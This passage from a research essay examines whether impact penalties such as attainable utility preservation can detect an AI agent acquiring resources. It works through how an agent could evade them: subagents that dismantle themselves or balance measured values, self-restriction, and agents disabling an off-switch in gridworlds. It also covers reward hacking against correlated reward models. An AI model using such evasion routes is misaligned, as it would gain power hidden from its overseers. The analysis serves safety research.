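where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get there and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. At $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is simply the best available probability of ever arriving. *Relative reachability* compares the agent's state $x$ with a baseline $b$, such as the state that doing nothing would have produced, and averages the losses over all $n$ states:

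$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

Suppose a description of the workshop has ten states, and the agent can reach four of them if it does nothing. If it buys the milling machine, it can reach three of those four and five new ones. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty is 0.1 because the agent can no longer reach one of the four states. The five new states don't affect the penalty. Taking absolute differences would give 0.6, and an evaluator interested only in acquisition could reverse the subtraction and get 0.5.

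Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice between penalising only losses and penalising all changes as independent of the choice of goals. In one of their experiments, the agent disabled its off-switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered all changes. However, they warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

The list includes every state in the description, but it can still miss a gain in power. For example, an agent might have two gambles available, one with an even chance of lasting outcomes A or C and another with an even chance of lasting outcomes B or D. It then gains two more even gambles, one between A and B and one between C and D. The reachability of each outcome stays at 0.5. But if either A or B would satisfy the agent, its chance of success rises from one half to certainty. Krakovna later considered goals of reaching any state in a given set,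 which would reveal this gain, but even ten states have 1,023 such sets.

Even one goal per state requires a lot of computation, because the reachability between every pair of states must be calculated. An environment described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure isn't tractable in environments more complex than gridworlds, the small grids of squares on which they tested it. They suggest using a set of representative states and giving more weight to the states people value being able to reach, which an agent could learn from human feedback. Someone would then have to choose what the set should represent.

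Turner gave an example of what happens when the goals are not chosen to cover what matters. An action rotates a distant shell of the observable universe, which the agent could never visit, by 180 degrees. The agent can no longer reach any of the states it could have reached before, because the stars are in different places in those states. Relative reachability therefore treats the action as a maximal loss, although the agent can still do everything nearby that it could do before. Shah replied that describing states by selected features would avoid this kind of problem.

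### How rich the list can be

Armstrong returned to the twenty billion questions when he examined AUP. He thought that a sufficiently rich proxy set might prevent an agent from evading the penalty, but would be so restrictive that it would probably stop the agent from doing anything. His paper with Levinstein explains how this could happen. Anything an AI does might be reported, and the report alone might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If every action disturbs something on the list, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. Designers who gradually relaxed the penalty could see the AI do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous without first becoming useful.

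Turner disagreed that a rich set must have this effect. His counterexample is the set of all goals that are weighted sums of camera pixel values. This set is infinite, but every goal in it depends only on which images the agent can obtain, and many ordinary actions barely affect that.

How the evaluator combines the goals also matters. Armstrong and Levinstein take the maximum over their utility functions, so adding another function can never lower the penalty. AUP divides the total change by the total attainable value, so adding goals that an action doesn't affect lowers the penalty for that action. The lower penalty leaves more room for ordinary work but can hide a real gain. For example, if an agent gains access to a bank and only one goal in a thousand reflects this, averaging shrinks that goal's contribution to almost nothing, whereas taking the maximum counts it in full.

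In a passage that Barnett quotes, Shah doubted more generally that an impact measure could avoid depending on human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let an AI do useful things. He had no proof, and Turner warned that similar predictions about impact measures had been wrong before.

Krakovna's proposal depends partly on human values, but this may be less demanding than it sounds. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argued that small errors are less dangerous in proxy goals than in an agent's own goal. A slightly wrong goal might lead to catastrophe if an agent optimises it, but probably not if an evaluator only uses it for measurement. If the evaluator mistakenly wrote a goal about painting boats instead of restoring them, the goal's attainable value would still rise when the agent got money.

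Omissions from the set of goals are harder to tolerate. Krakovna was concerned with side effects, so her sample would include things people would be sorry to lose. To detect acquisition, an evaluator needs goals that the agent could achieve better with more money, more computing power or wider access. Choosing goals this way requires the evaluator to decide in advance which resources to look for, and much of the appeal of proxy goals was avoiding that decision.

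## The case that a capable agent can gain power without moving any measured goal

Proxy goals have the same weakness whether they are random or carefully chosen. A goal's attainable value is what an agent would achieve if it switched to pursuing that goal. An agent that never intends to switch can change what would happen if it did, with little disruption to its own plans. Turner and Stuart Armstrong both described agents that do this to gain a great deal of power while the measured values stay flat.

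Turner's example uses the survival goal. He imagined a superintelligent agent building a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the agent ever starts acting to maximise its survival, the machine limits it to the survival value it had before. Otherwise the machine doesn't interfere. The agent can then gather resources for its own goal without changing its attainable value for survival.

In the earlier calculation, cutting the risk of shutdown raised the survival goal's attainable value from about 200 to about 244. If the machine restores the old risk whenever the agent tries to use its new resources for survival, the value stays at about 200 and the penalty is zero.

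Turner expected an intensive search for plans with no measured gain in power to find plans like this one, because agents usually gain power to serve their own goals.

The trick has a limit, because the maximum that defines attainable value includes the policy $\pi$ that the agent really follows. For every proxy goal $R_i$,

$$V^{\pi}_{R_i}(s) \le V^*_{R_i}(s).$$

If the measured value for survival is still 200, the agent's real prospects of survival can't be better than 200. It may own a data centre, but it can't be using the data centre to make itself harder to switch off. A second agent loosens this limit, because the survival goal measures only whether the first agent is on.

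### A corridor with teleporters

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot in a world of squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square in any direction, handle objects in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. Its own goal, worth 1, is for a robot to press a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. There is an alcove with a teleporter every three squares along the top of the corridor. A robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this world.

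The evaluator has a single proxy goal, worth $\Omega$ if a robot is ever on a red button. Nothing connects the button to the rest of the map, so the robot can reach it only by teleporting, which takes one turn. If the nearest teleporter is $k$ turns away, the robot's attainable value is $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$.

Take $\Omega = 100$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot that starts two moves from a teleporter. Its attainable value is 72.9, and stays at 72.9 if it does nothing. One step further away reduces the value to 65.61, and one step closer raises it to 81. The penalties are the differences:

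$$\text{away:}\quad \Omega(\gamma^{k+1}-\gamma^{k+2}) = 100\,(0.729-0.6561) = 7.29$$

$$\text{closer:}\quad \Omega(\gamma^{k}-\gamma^{k+1}) = 100\,(0.81-0.729) = 8.1$$

(Turner's $Q$ values discount both situations by one further step, which lowers these penalties by a tenth and changes nothing else.) Pressing the blue button is worth at most 1, so the robot won't move closer to a teleporter or farther from one. Armstrong placed the alcoves at alternating depths so that the robot can zigzag down the corridor and always be exactly two moves from a teleporter. It presses the blue button without incurring a penalty and never learns to teleport. So far, one well-chosen proxy goal has worked as an evaluator would want.

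Armstrong then puts the parts for a second robot within reach. The first robot assembles this subagent in a square to the side while staying two moves from a teleporter. Throughout the assembly, the quickest way to get a robot onto the red button is for the first robot to walk to the teleporter. Its attainable value is 72.9 whether it adds another part or does nothing, so building the subagent incurs no penalty.

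Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing for the rest of time. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so it is zero at every later step, whatever the subagent does. In the three turns after construction ends, the subagent walks to the teleporter, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button. If the walk down the corridor takes 30 turns and construction takes 10, the subagent presses the button on turn 13, for a discounted reward of 0.25 instead of the 0.04 from walking.

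One commenter suggested that the trick works because the calculation treats the first robot differently from everything else. It assumes that the first robot takes up the proxy goal, but it treats the subagent as a known part of the world, whose response the first robot can choose in advance. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

The problem remains under a different baseline. Suppose the evaluator compares the present with a world in which the first robot had never acted, where its attainable value would still be 72.9. A subagent that can teleport could carry the first robot to the red button almost at once, which would normally raise the value. But the subagent can commit to making the trip only when asked, and only after a delay. If asking takes one turn and the delay is two, the attainable value is again $100 \times 0.9^3 = 72.9$, and the first robot never actually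 asks. If the penalty covers only increases, the subagent can take the first robot apart, since that lowers the value.

### From one proxy goal to a whole list

*In theory: does building the subagent have an "impact"?* (2020), a companion essay, extends the argument to a proxy set of any size. It assumes that the agent can build the subagent in one action, that the subagent can see which policy the agent is following, and that the subagent can dismantle itself. It also assumes that the subagent's plan serves each proxy goal less well than pursuing that goal directly would. The subagent dismantles itself if the agent starts maximising a proxy goal on the next turn, and otherwise carries on with its plan.

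Attainable value is calculated as though the agent does start maximising the proxy goal. In that hypothetical the subagent no longer exists, so for every goal on the list

$$Q_{R_i}(s,\text{build}) = Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The penalty for building it is zero for three proxy goals or three thousand.

Dismantling is the simplest way to balance the values, but a subagent can also balance them by choosing how often to help. The workshop agent's attainable values for kitchens, boats and toys were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. Suppose a subagent with plenty of money could raise them to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 by helping, or reduce them all to zero by getting in the way. If it commits to helping with probability 4/7 for kitchens, 1/2 for boats and 5/8 for toys, and to getting in the way otherwise, the expected values are still 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The plan that improved only chairs could have produced its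 readings this way. If an evaluator adds a fourth goal, the subagent needs to make one more commitment.

The essay also argues that the penalty might encourage agents to build subagents. Most useful actions change attainable values a little, and few affect every goal in a way that makes the changes cancel out. An intelligent subagent could balance these effects, so building one may be the best way for an agent to keep its penalty low while it works.

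*In theory* acknowledges its weakest point, the assumption that construction takes a single action. Real construction takes many, and a half-finished machine that the agent could still program for any purpose might raise attainable value for many goals. The essay answers that nobody has proved a penalty-free route impossible, so a superintelligent agent should find one in most situations. This argument is weak, because the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't show that a route exists. A reader of the corridor example made the related objection that a subagent weakening its maker should itself trigger a large penalty, unless the subagent could undo the damage.

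Even a successful subagent is limited in what it can do. Armstrong showed this in another small world, where the robot can walk to the red button and starts eight turns away from it. The evaluator compares the robot with one that never acted and penalises only increases. The robot must therefore stay at least eight squares from the red button, which makes its route to the blue button 28 turns long. A subagent can go directly, in nine turns, because its own distance from the red button doesn't count.

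If the red button lies on the direct route, the subagent has to take the long way round. As it approached the button, the first robot would need only to wait for the proxy goal to come true, so the first robot's attainable value would climb towards the maximum. Armstrong describes this as a rule against having the power to do something turning into a rule against doing it. The proxy set then works much like the twenty billion questions. Armstrong concluded that subagents mostly defeat AUP under this baseline. He thought relative reachability held up better, because it is meant to keep many states reachable for the agent, and a subagent doesn't undermine that.

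The listed goals are therefore still somewhat useful to an evaluator, because an agent with hidden power can't bring about more of a listed outcome than the measurement allows. If the list includes "the agent's accounts hold a great deal of money", the agent can't fill those accounts undetected, though it might be able to fill someone else's.

### Measuring the agent's own goal

Turner responded to the survival loophole by measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal $R$ instead of using proxies. The workshop plan that raised attainable value for chairs from 0.20 to 0.95 would then count as a gain of 0.75. The restraining machine would be useless, because holding the agent back whenever it pursued $R$ would prevent it from achieving its own goal.

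An AUP agent doesn't maximise $R$, though. It maximises $R$ minus a penalty, so perhaps it could get much better at that while its attainable value for $R$ stayed flat. Turner pointed out that the penalty only ever subtracts, which gives

$$V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s) \le V^*_R(s)$$

in every state. Keeping attainable value for $R$ down therefore puts a ceiling on the agent's ability to achieve its combined objective. The agent can still improve up to that ceiling, which didn't strike Turner as a serious problem.

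He made three further changes. If delivering a chair pays a reward straight away, the agent's attainable value for chairs is higher after delivering one than after doing nothing, and a simple comparison would penalise it for doing its job. Turner therefore ignored the immediate reward and compared only the situations that follow. He also rescaled the penalty, to catch the small gains near the top of the range that worried him most. The new denominator is the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Finally, he penalised only increases, since a modest plan often uses up opportunities. The result is

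$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left\{0,\;\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')\mid \varnothing]\right\}}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Turner tested this on a gridworld with an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch at any $\lambda$ up to 1 under an earlier version of AUP, but only at $\lambda$ of 0.125 or less under the new one. Krakovna objected that one gridworld was far too little evidence, and that the method might either optimise the reward as usual or do nothing, depending on $\lambda$. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, noted that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to collect as much reward as it can in a single step.

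The rescaling would also hide the size of some gains from a tripwire. When rewards depend only on the state and $a$ is the best action for $R$, the denominator equals $\gamma$ times the numerator, so the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$ however large the gain. Buying a better saw and taking over a data centre would produce the same reading if each was the agent's best action at the time. That may be acceptable in a penalty meant to keep the agent away from its optimal policy, but an evaluator who wants to tell a large acquisition from a small one needs the unscaled difference.

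Shah doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had described it as optimising a goal without becoming more able to optimise it, and Shah replied that only actions that pay off immediately fit that description. Turner countered with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier with fewer defects. Shah thought the instruction made sense only because it named the forbidden improvements. Turner called these good questions and left them for later.

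Krakovna gave an example of harm that doesn't require gaining power. An AI whose goal is to design new viruses would get better at it by reading biology textbooks. The own-goal penalty would therefore discourage reading them, but not letting a virus escape, because a pandemic doesn't help the AI design viruses. This is a serious flaw in a general safety measure, but it matters much less to an evaluator looking only for resource acquisition.

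A bigger problem for that evaluator is that the method requires knowing $R$, whereas proxy goals require no knowledge of what the agent is pursuing. In AUP the designer writes the reward function, but that function may not be what the agent pursues. Turner later added a note to his proposal calling it a misconception that reward functions specify a trained system's goals. If he is right, an evaluator who measured attainable value for the training reward would be using one more proxy.

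### Changing what the agent could do

The own-goal penalty also has a loophole, which a commenter called Ofer found and Armstrong adapted to use a subagent. Suppose building the subagent takes $N$ turns and is close to the best thing the agent can do for $R$. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent is programmed to hold the agent back for one turn and then start maximising $R$. If the agent finishes one turn late, the subagent starts maximising $R$ at once.

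With $N = 10$ and three turns for the subagent to reach the blue button, finishing on time gives a reward on turn $10+1+3 = 14$. Pausing for a turn and finishing late gives it on turn $11+3 = 14$. Both are worth $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$, so at every turn of the construction, continuing looks no better than doing nothing, and the agent incurs no penalty. The lost turn reduces its reward from 0.25 to 0.23. After that it does nothing, and the penalty stays at zero.

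Armstrong later stated the problem without subagents. Attainable value is a maximum over the policies an agent could follow, and an agent that can restrict its own future actions can remove policies from that set. It needs to keep only the policy it intends to follow and any others needed to hold the measured values where they were. In the world with the 28-turn detour, a robot that could stop itself from turning while it walked could go directly past the red button. Its attainable value would never rise because it could never step onto the button. Armstrong used subagents mainly because they make such restrictions easy to picture.

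Turner basically agreed with this diagnosis and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. When he first read the corridor example, he called the gap between an agent's real powers and their formal measurement the main open challenge in the field, but he still expected a solution. He wrote that people had often announced that some problem doomed AUP, and that each problem had turned out to be a fixable design choice. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five solved problems, for example, the chance of solving the sixth would be 6/7.

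That rule treats all the problems alike, but there is reason to think this one is different. Turner conceded that no other improvement to AUP had solved it, which he considered some evidence, though not strong evidence, of its difficulty. The earlier repairs changed the list of goals, the scaling or the direction of the penalty, but they all kept the maximum in the definition of attainable value, which self-restriction exploits. In a later exchange with Krakovna, Turner accepted that an agent could hold its attainable values for random proxy goals constant and gain catastrophic power without a penalty. He wasn't sure that a different baseline would help.

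Armstrong hasn't shown that a capable agent can always evade the measurement. His examples rely on worlds that suit his argument, and his general argument skips the construction stage, where detection seems most likely. But AUP had to be safe as part of the objective of an agent that searches for gaps, so one general kind of gap that is easy to exploit is enough to put the burden of proof on its defenders. Turner is right that nobody has proved a sound measure impossible, but he hasn't produced one, and adding or improving proxy goals wouldn't address the problem.

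The argument is weaker when the agent has no incentive to evade the tripwire. Such an agent has no reason to build a machine to hold itself back, and if it buys servers in the ordinary way, its attainable values will rise.

### Optimising an incomplete measure

Subagents are an elaborate example of a common problem, often called Goodhart's law. A measure that works well enough while nobody is trying to influence it may stop working once somebody optimises it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this for measures that leave something out.

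In this model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only $J < L$ of them. The person's true utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so resources are finite. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. If the robot's optimisation converges to a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest value, because otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve one the proxy includes.

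This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest value might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it to be intolerable. The condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute brings true utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

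Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but they measure only the first two. No attribute can go below zero, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards the measured attributes, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. It continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the proxy is highest and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

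An AUP agent is in a somewhat similar position, since its objective penalises changes in its ability to achieve the listed goals but not changes in its other abilities. But the theorem doesn't transfer directly. It assumes that gains in one attribute must eventually come at the expense of another, whereas an agent acquires resources to loosen that constraint. The argument for random proxy goals is that attainable values rise together when the constraint loosens. The theorem also requires something to optimise the proxy, which doesn't happen if an evaluator only reads the measurements and the readings have no effect on the agent.

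Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep the omitted attributes exactly as they are, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. The second is for a person to keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. By analogy, an evaluator could replace the proxy goals regularly, which should make it harder for an agent to prepare for them. Replacing them wouldn't help against a subagent that dismantles itself whenever its maker pursues any goal other than the maker's own.

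A proxy can include everything important and still go wrong if it also gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies this case. In its main example, the agent receives a reward of $M$ for reaching the final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying at the intermediate goal gives $M/20$ per step. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, going for the final goal averages only about $M/1000$ per step, so an agent that maximises its average reward never leaves the intermediate goal. If the intermediate goal is holding money, an agent that is slightly over-rewarded for resources keeps them indefinitely. This supports the worry about open-ended acquisition more than it supports doubts about detection, since such an agent isn't hiding anything.

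### Errors that every measure shares

Using several measures is a natural defence, since a plan that evades one might not evade the others. Researchers have tested this idea extensively on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Training a language model to get high scores often produces reward hacking, where the scores rise but the answers don't improve.

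Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models in groups of five and combined their scores. In one test, they used the scores to choose the best of many candidate summaries and counted how often the choice beat an ordinary summary from the same language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models that shared their initial training on general text, and to 90% with five trained separately from the beginning.

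All five reward models failed to catch some habits. When the researchers trained a model to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training makes a model's answers so different from the reward models' training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

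In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on the average of $n$ reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of models halves the shortfall. Their proof assumes that the models are drawn independently and that their errors average out to zero. They leave systematic bias for future work.

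Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the case in which errors don't cancel. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join, this never exceeds $1/\rho$. In their tests, panels of four real reward models were worth about 1.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes them worth 2.18, and even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

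Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against a group of evaluators improved more smoothly than one trained against a single evaluator, but then collapsed in the same way, with its reward still rising while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

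Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. If an answer's true quality rises by any amount $h$ and every judge's error falls by $h$, all the scores stay the same. Comparing the scores therefore can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one that all the judges overrate, because disagreement shows only the errors that differ between judges. The paper's bound on how far a selected answer's score can exceed its quality also grows slowly with the number of answers searched.

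Reward models pick up shared errors from similar data, whereas an evaluator can choose proxy goals as different as kitchens and toys. But all the attainable values come from one calculation, which uses one definition of inaction and one assumption about which abilities belong to the agent. A subagent that balances the values exploits that calculation, so its effect on the list resembles a shared error, and an evaluator who sees three unchanged values can't tell this case from one in which the agent has gained nothing.

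Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. For resource acquisition, the outside evidence could be a direct count of the money and machines controlled by the agent and anything it has built. The evaluator would have to decide what counts as a resource and what counts as a subagent. Armstrong doubted that anyone could settle what counts as a subagent. An agent could get the same help from a boulder it had set rolling in the right direction as from a subagent, yet it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it took up a different goal.

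## Whether attainable values rise and fall together in experiments

Only an agent that wants to keep its readings flat has a reason to balance them with a subagent. For any other agent, a short list of proxy goals detects resource acquisition if the actions that bring power raise attainable value on most goals at once. Turner's common-currency argument implies that they do. The relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small simulated worlds.

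### Random goals in five gridworlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five levels, each a small grid of squares. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. In four levels it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earns 1 for rescuing a vase. Each level also allows a side effect that the reward ignores:

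- *Options*: the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- *Damage*: the quickest route runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- *Correction*: the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off-switch.
- *Offset*: after saving the vase from a conveyor belt, the agent may put it back to cancel its own effect.
- *Interference*: the agent may block a pallet that is already on its way to a person.

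The researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. An agent that wedged the crate and reached the goal therefore scored −1, worse than doing nothing.

For each trial they drew 30 proxy goals by giving every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, so nothing in these goals singled out crates or people. The agent learned its attainable values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random in the first 4,000. It then reached the goal without wedging the crate or hitting the person. When the researchers varied the number of goals, five were enough. They reasoned that if attainable values were unrelated, they would have needed to draw an enormous number of goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects". *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's essay on these results, adds that having fewer goals hurt performance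 most in Options, which had significantly more states than the other levels.

AUP's success with five random goals is evidence that random goals can carry useful information, but it doesn't show that attainable values rise and fall together. AUP adds up the absolute changes in these values, so it counts gains and losses alike. Its success shows that the side effects noticeably changed some of the values, in one direction or the other.

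The side effects were also large relative to the size of the worlds. Suppose that wedging the crate puts half of all states out of reach. A random goal then has a 50% chance of losing its best state, and the chance that at least one of five such goals does is $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%. If an action removed only 1% of the states, the chance would be about 5%.

The penalty also did not have to be large to change the agent's behaviour. In Options, the agent had another route to the goal, and at $\gamma = 0.996$ a four-step detour reduces the reward by only about 1.6%. A small difference in penalty between the two routes could therefore decide which one the agent took, but an alarm would need a clearer signal.

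The discount factor $\gamma$ also affected performance. When $\gamma$ was low, the proxy values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so just moving around led to a substantial penalty. Performance in Options was best at a $\gamma$ of about 0.996 and declined as $\gamma$ approached 1, because the attainable values took longer to learn.

### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues then varied their design choices and compared the results with relative reachability, which gives every state its own goal. In this table, a pass means the best possible outcome in that level.

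| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, values compared after nine steps | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, values compared after one step | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
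| AUP, counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Every penalised agent passed Options and Damage, so those levels show no difference between the methods. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. They credited the differences in the table to these design choices, so the table is no reason to prefer random goals to a goal for every state.

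Correction is the level most relevant to power. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the off-switch, so ideally it accepts shutdown and gets no reward. An agent without a penalty disables the switch.

An agent that compares attainable values after one step also disables the switch, because if it waited, it could still disable the switch on the next step. With the values of 250 and 249 from the earlier survival example, the scaled penalty is about 0.004, which at $\lambda = 0.67$ reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.003. The reward for reaching the goal square is far larger.

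The one-step agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, for reasons that had little to do with shutdown. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any of the proxy goals and all the attainable values fall to zero. The scaled penalty is then exactly 1, and the reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward is negative, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal and therefore none to disable the switch.

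The nine-step version makes the comparison after the agent that waited has shut down, when its attainable values are zero. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch is then close to 1, which lowers the agent's reward by about 0.67. By the same formula, ending the episode at the goal would lower it by another 0.67. Together these deductions would exceed the reward of 1, though neither would alone. The exact length of the simulation made no difference as long as it included the shutdown.

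Measures that counted only losses failed to detect the disabled switch because avoiding shutdown lowers none of the values, and they would miss an agent hiding from its operators for the same reason. This is the most useful result in the table for an evaluator looking for resource acquisition. A measure that counted only gains would have detected the disabled switch as well as one that counted all changes.

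It is still a special case. The values move together in Correction because shutdown ends every goal, so even the values of otherwise unrelated random goals would fall together. Suppose two goals have unrelated attainable values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the agent is on, and values of zero when it is off. If the agent is off in half the states, the correlation between the two goals' values across all states is 0.6. An evaluator who saw that figure might expect the values to move together when the agent gains or loses money too, but the correlation would come entirely from the off states.

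### One learned goal in SafeLife

Random rewards for individual states are impractical in a larger world, because any of billions of states could have the highest reward and an agent would need far too much experience to learn how to reach it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues therefore generated a proxy goal differently. They used SafeLife, a collection of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread and change a whole pattern.

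The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, but not for leaving green patterns alone. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent.

To make the proxy goal, they had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and recorded the pictures it saw. They used these pictures to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. This one compressed each picture to a single number, which was the reward for the only proxy goal. The agent trained for a million steps to estimate attainable value for this goal. It then learned the task under a gradually increasing penalty, for another 3.9 million steps in most tasks. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with one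 whose proxy reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture.

| Task | Side effects with the learned goal, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects with the random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 27.8% | higher | slightly reduced |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | equal | not reduced |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower | slightly worse than the learned goal |
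| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | 52% |

Surprisingly, one goal with no information about green patterns helped, and in two tasks the agent earned more reward than it did without the penalty. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers also ran the first task while testing other settings, and there the same default configuration left just over half of the side effects instead of 27.8%. They report that the results seemed sensitive to which worlds the generator produced.

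They suspected that destroying a pattern lowers attainable value for a wide range of goals, so nearly any of them could be used to detect the damage. If so, the random sum should have worked about as well as the autoencoder, but it clearly did so only on the last task. An autoencoder has to retain whatever varies most between pictures, and when an agent wanders at random through fragile patterns, that may well include the damage it does to them. The learned goal may therefore have been closer to the side-effect score than "random" suggests. A random sum may also be harder to learn, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

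A second possibility is that the penalty helped the agent learn. Once main training began, the penalised agent learned faster than the unpenalised one, so the researchers wondered whether the penalty was acting as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour. A shaping reward could improve behaviour even if attainable values were not correlated across goals.

A much simpler method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state, without measuring attainable value. On two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, it prevented more side effects than AUP, and on the third both did well, though the agent usually earned less reward with the simpler method. On the task where new cells appeared at random, the simpler method usually kept the agent from earning any reward, while AUP worked well. That task is therefore the best evidence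 that measuring attainable value adds something.

### More goals, worse results

The most puzzling result came from using more proxy goals. Additional goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but when Turner and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight goals on the first SafeLife task, performance was poor with more than two. This surprised them, and they had no explanation for it.

Neither simple account of attainable values predicts this. Additional goals should reveal more damage if the values for different goals were unrelated, and should be redundant but harmless if the values rose and fell together.

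The researchers changed one setting at a time, so the autoencoder still produced a single number when they tried four or eight goals. A goal built from that number can only be the number itself or a multiple of it. The eight goals were therefore effectively one goal, with eight separately trained networks estimating its attainable value. The poor results probably reflect errors or instability in training, and they provide no evidence about whether the attainable values of different goals rise and fall together.

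In a more informative part of the same test, the researchers let the autoencoder produce 4, 16 or 64 numbers and used a random weighted sum of them as the goal. These goals differed from one another, and for every number of training worlds, even the worst version of AUP caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent. But more detailed goals were harder to learn and usually came with more side effects. An evaluator who wants varied proxy goals may have to accept less accurate estimates of their attainable values.

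### Damage to patterns and gains in resources

SafeLife measures destruction. An agent that disturbs a green pattern usually can't restore it, and these worlds contain nothing like money or computing power for the agent to accumulate. Damage and acquisition both change what an agent can do, but evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

A result in the appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* makes the difference clearer. Suppose an agent in state $s$ can reach state $s'$ for certain in $k$ steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1,

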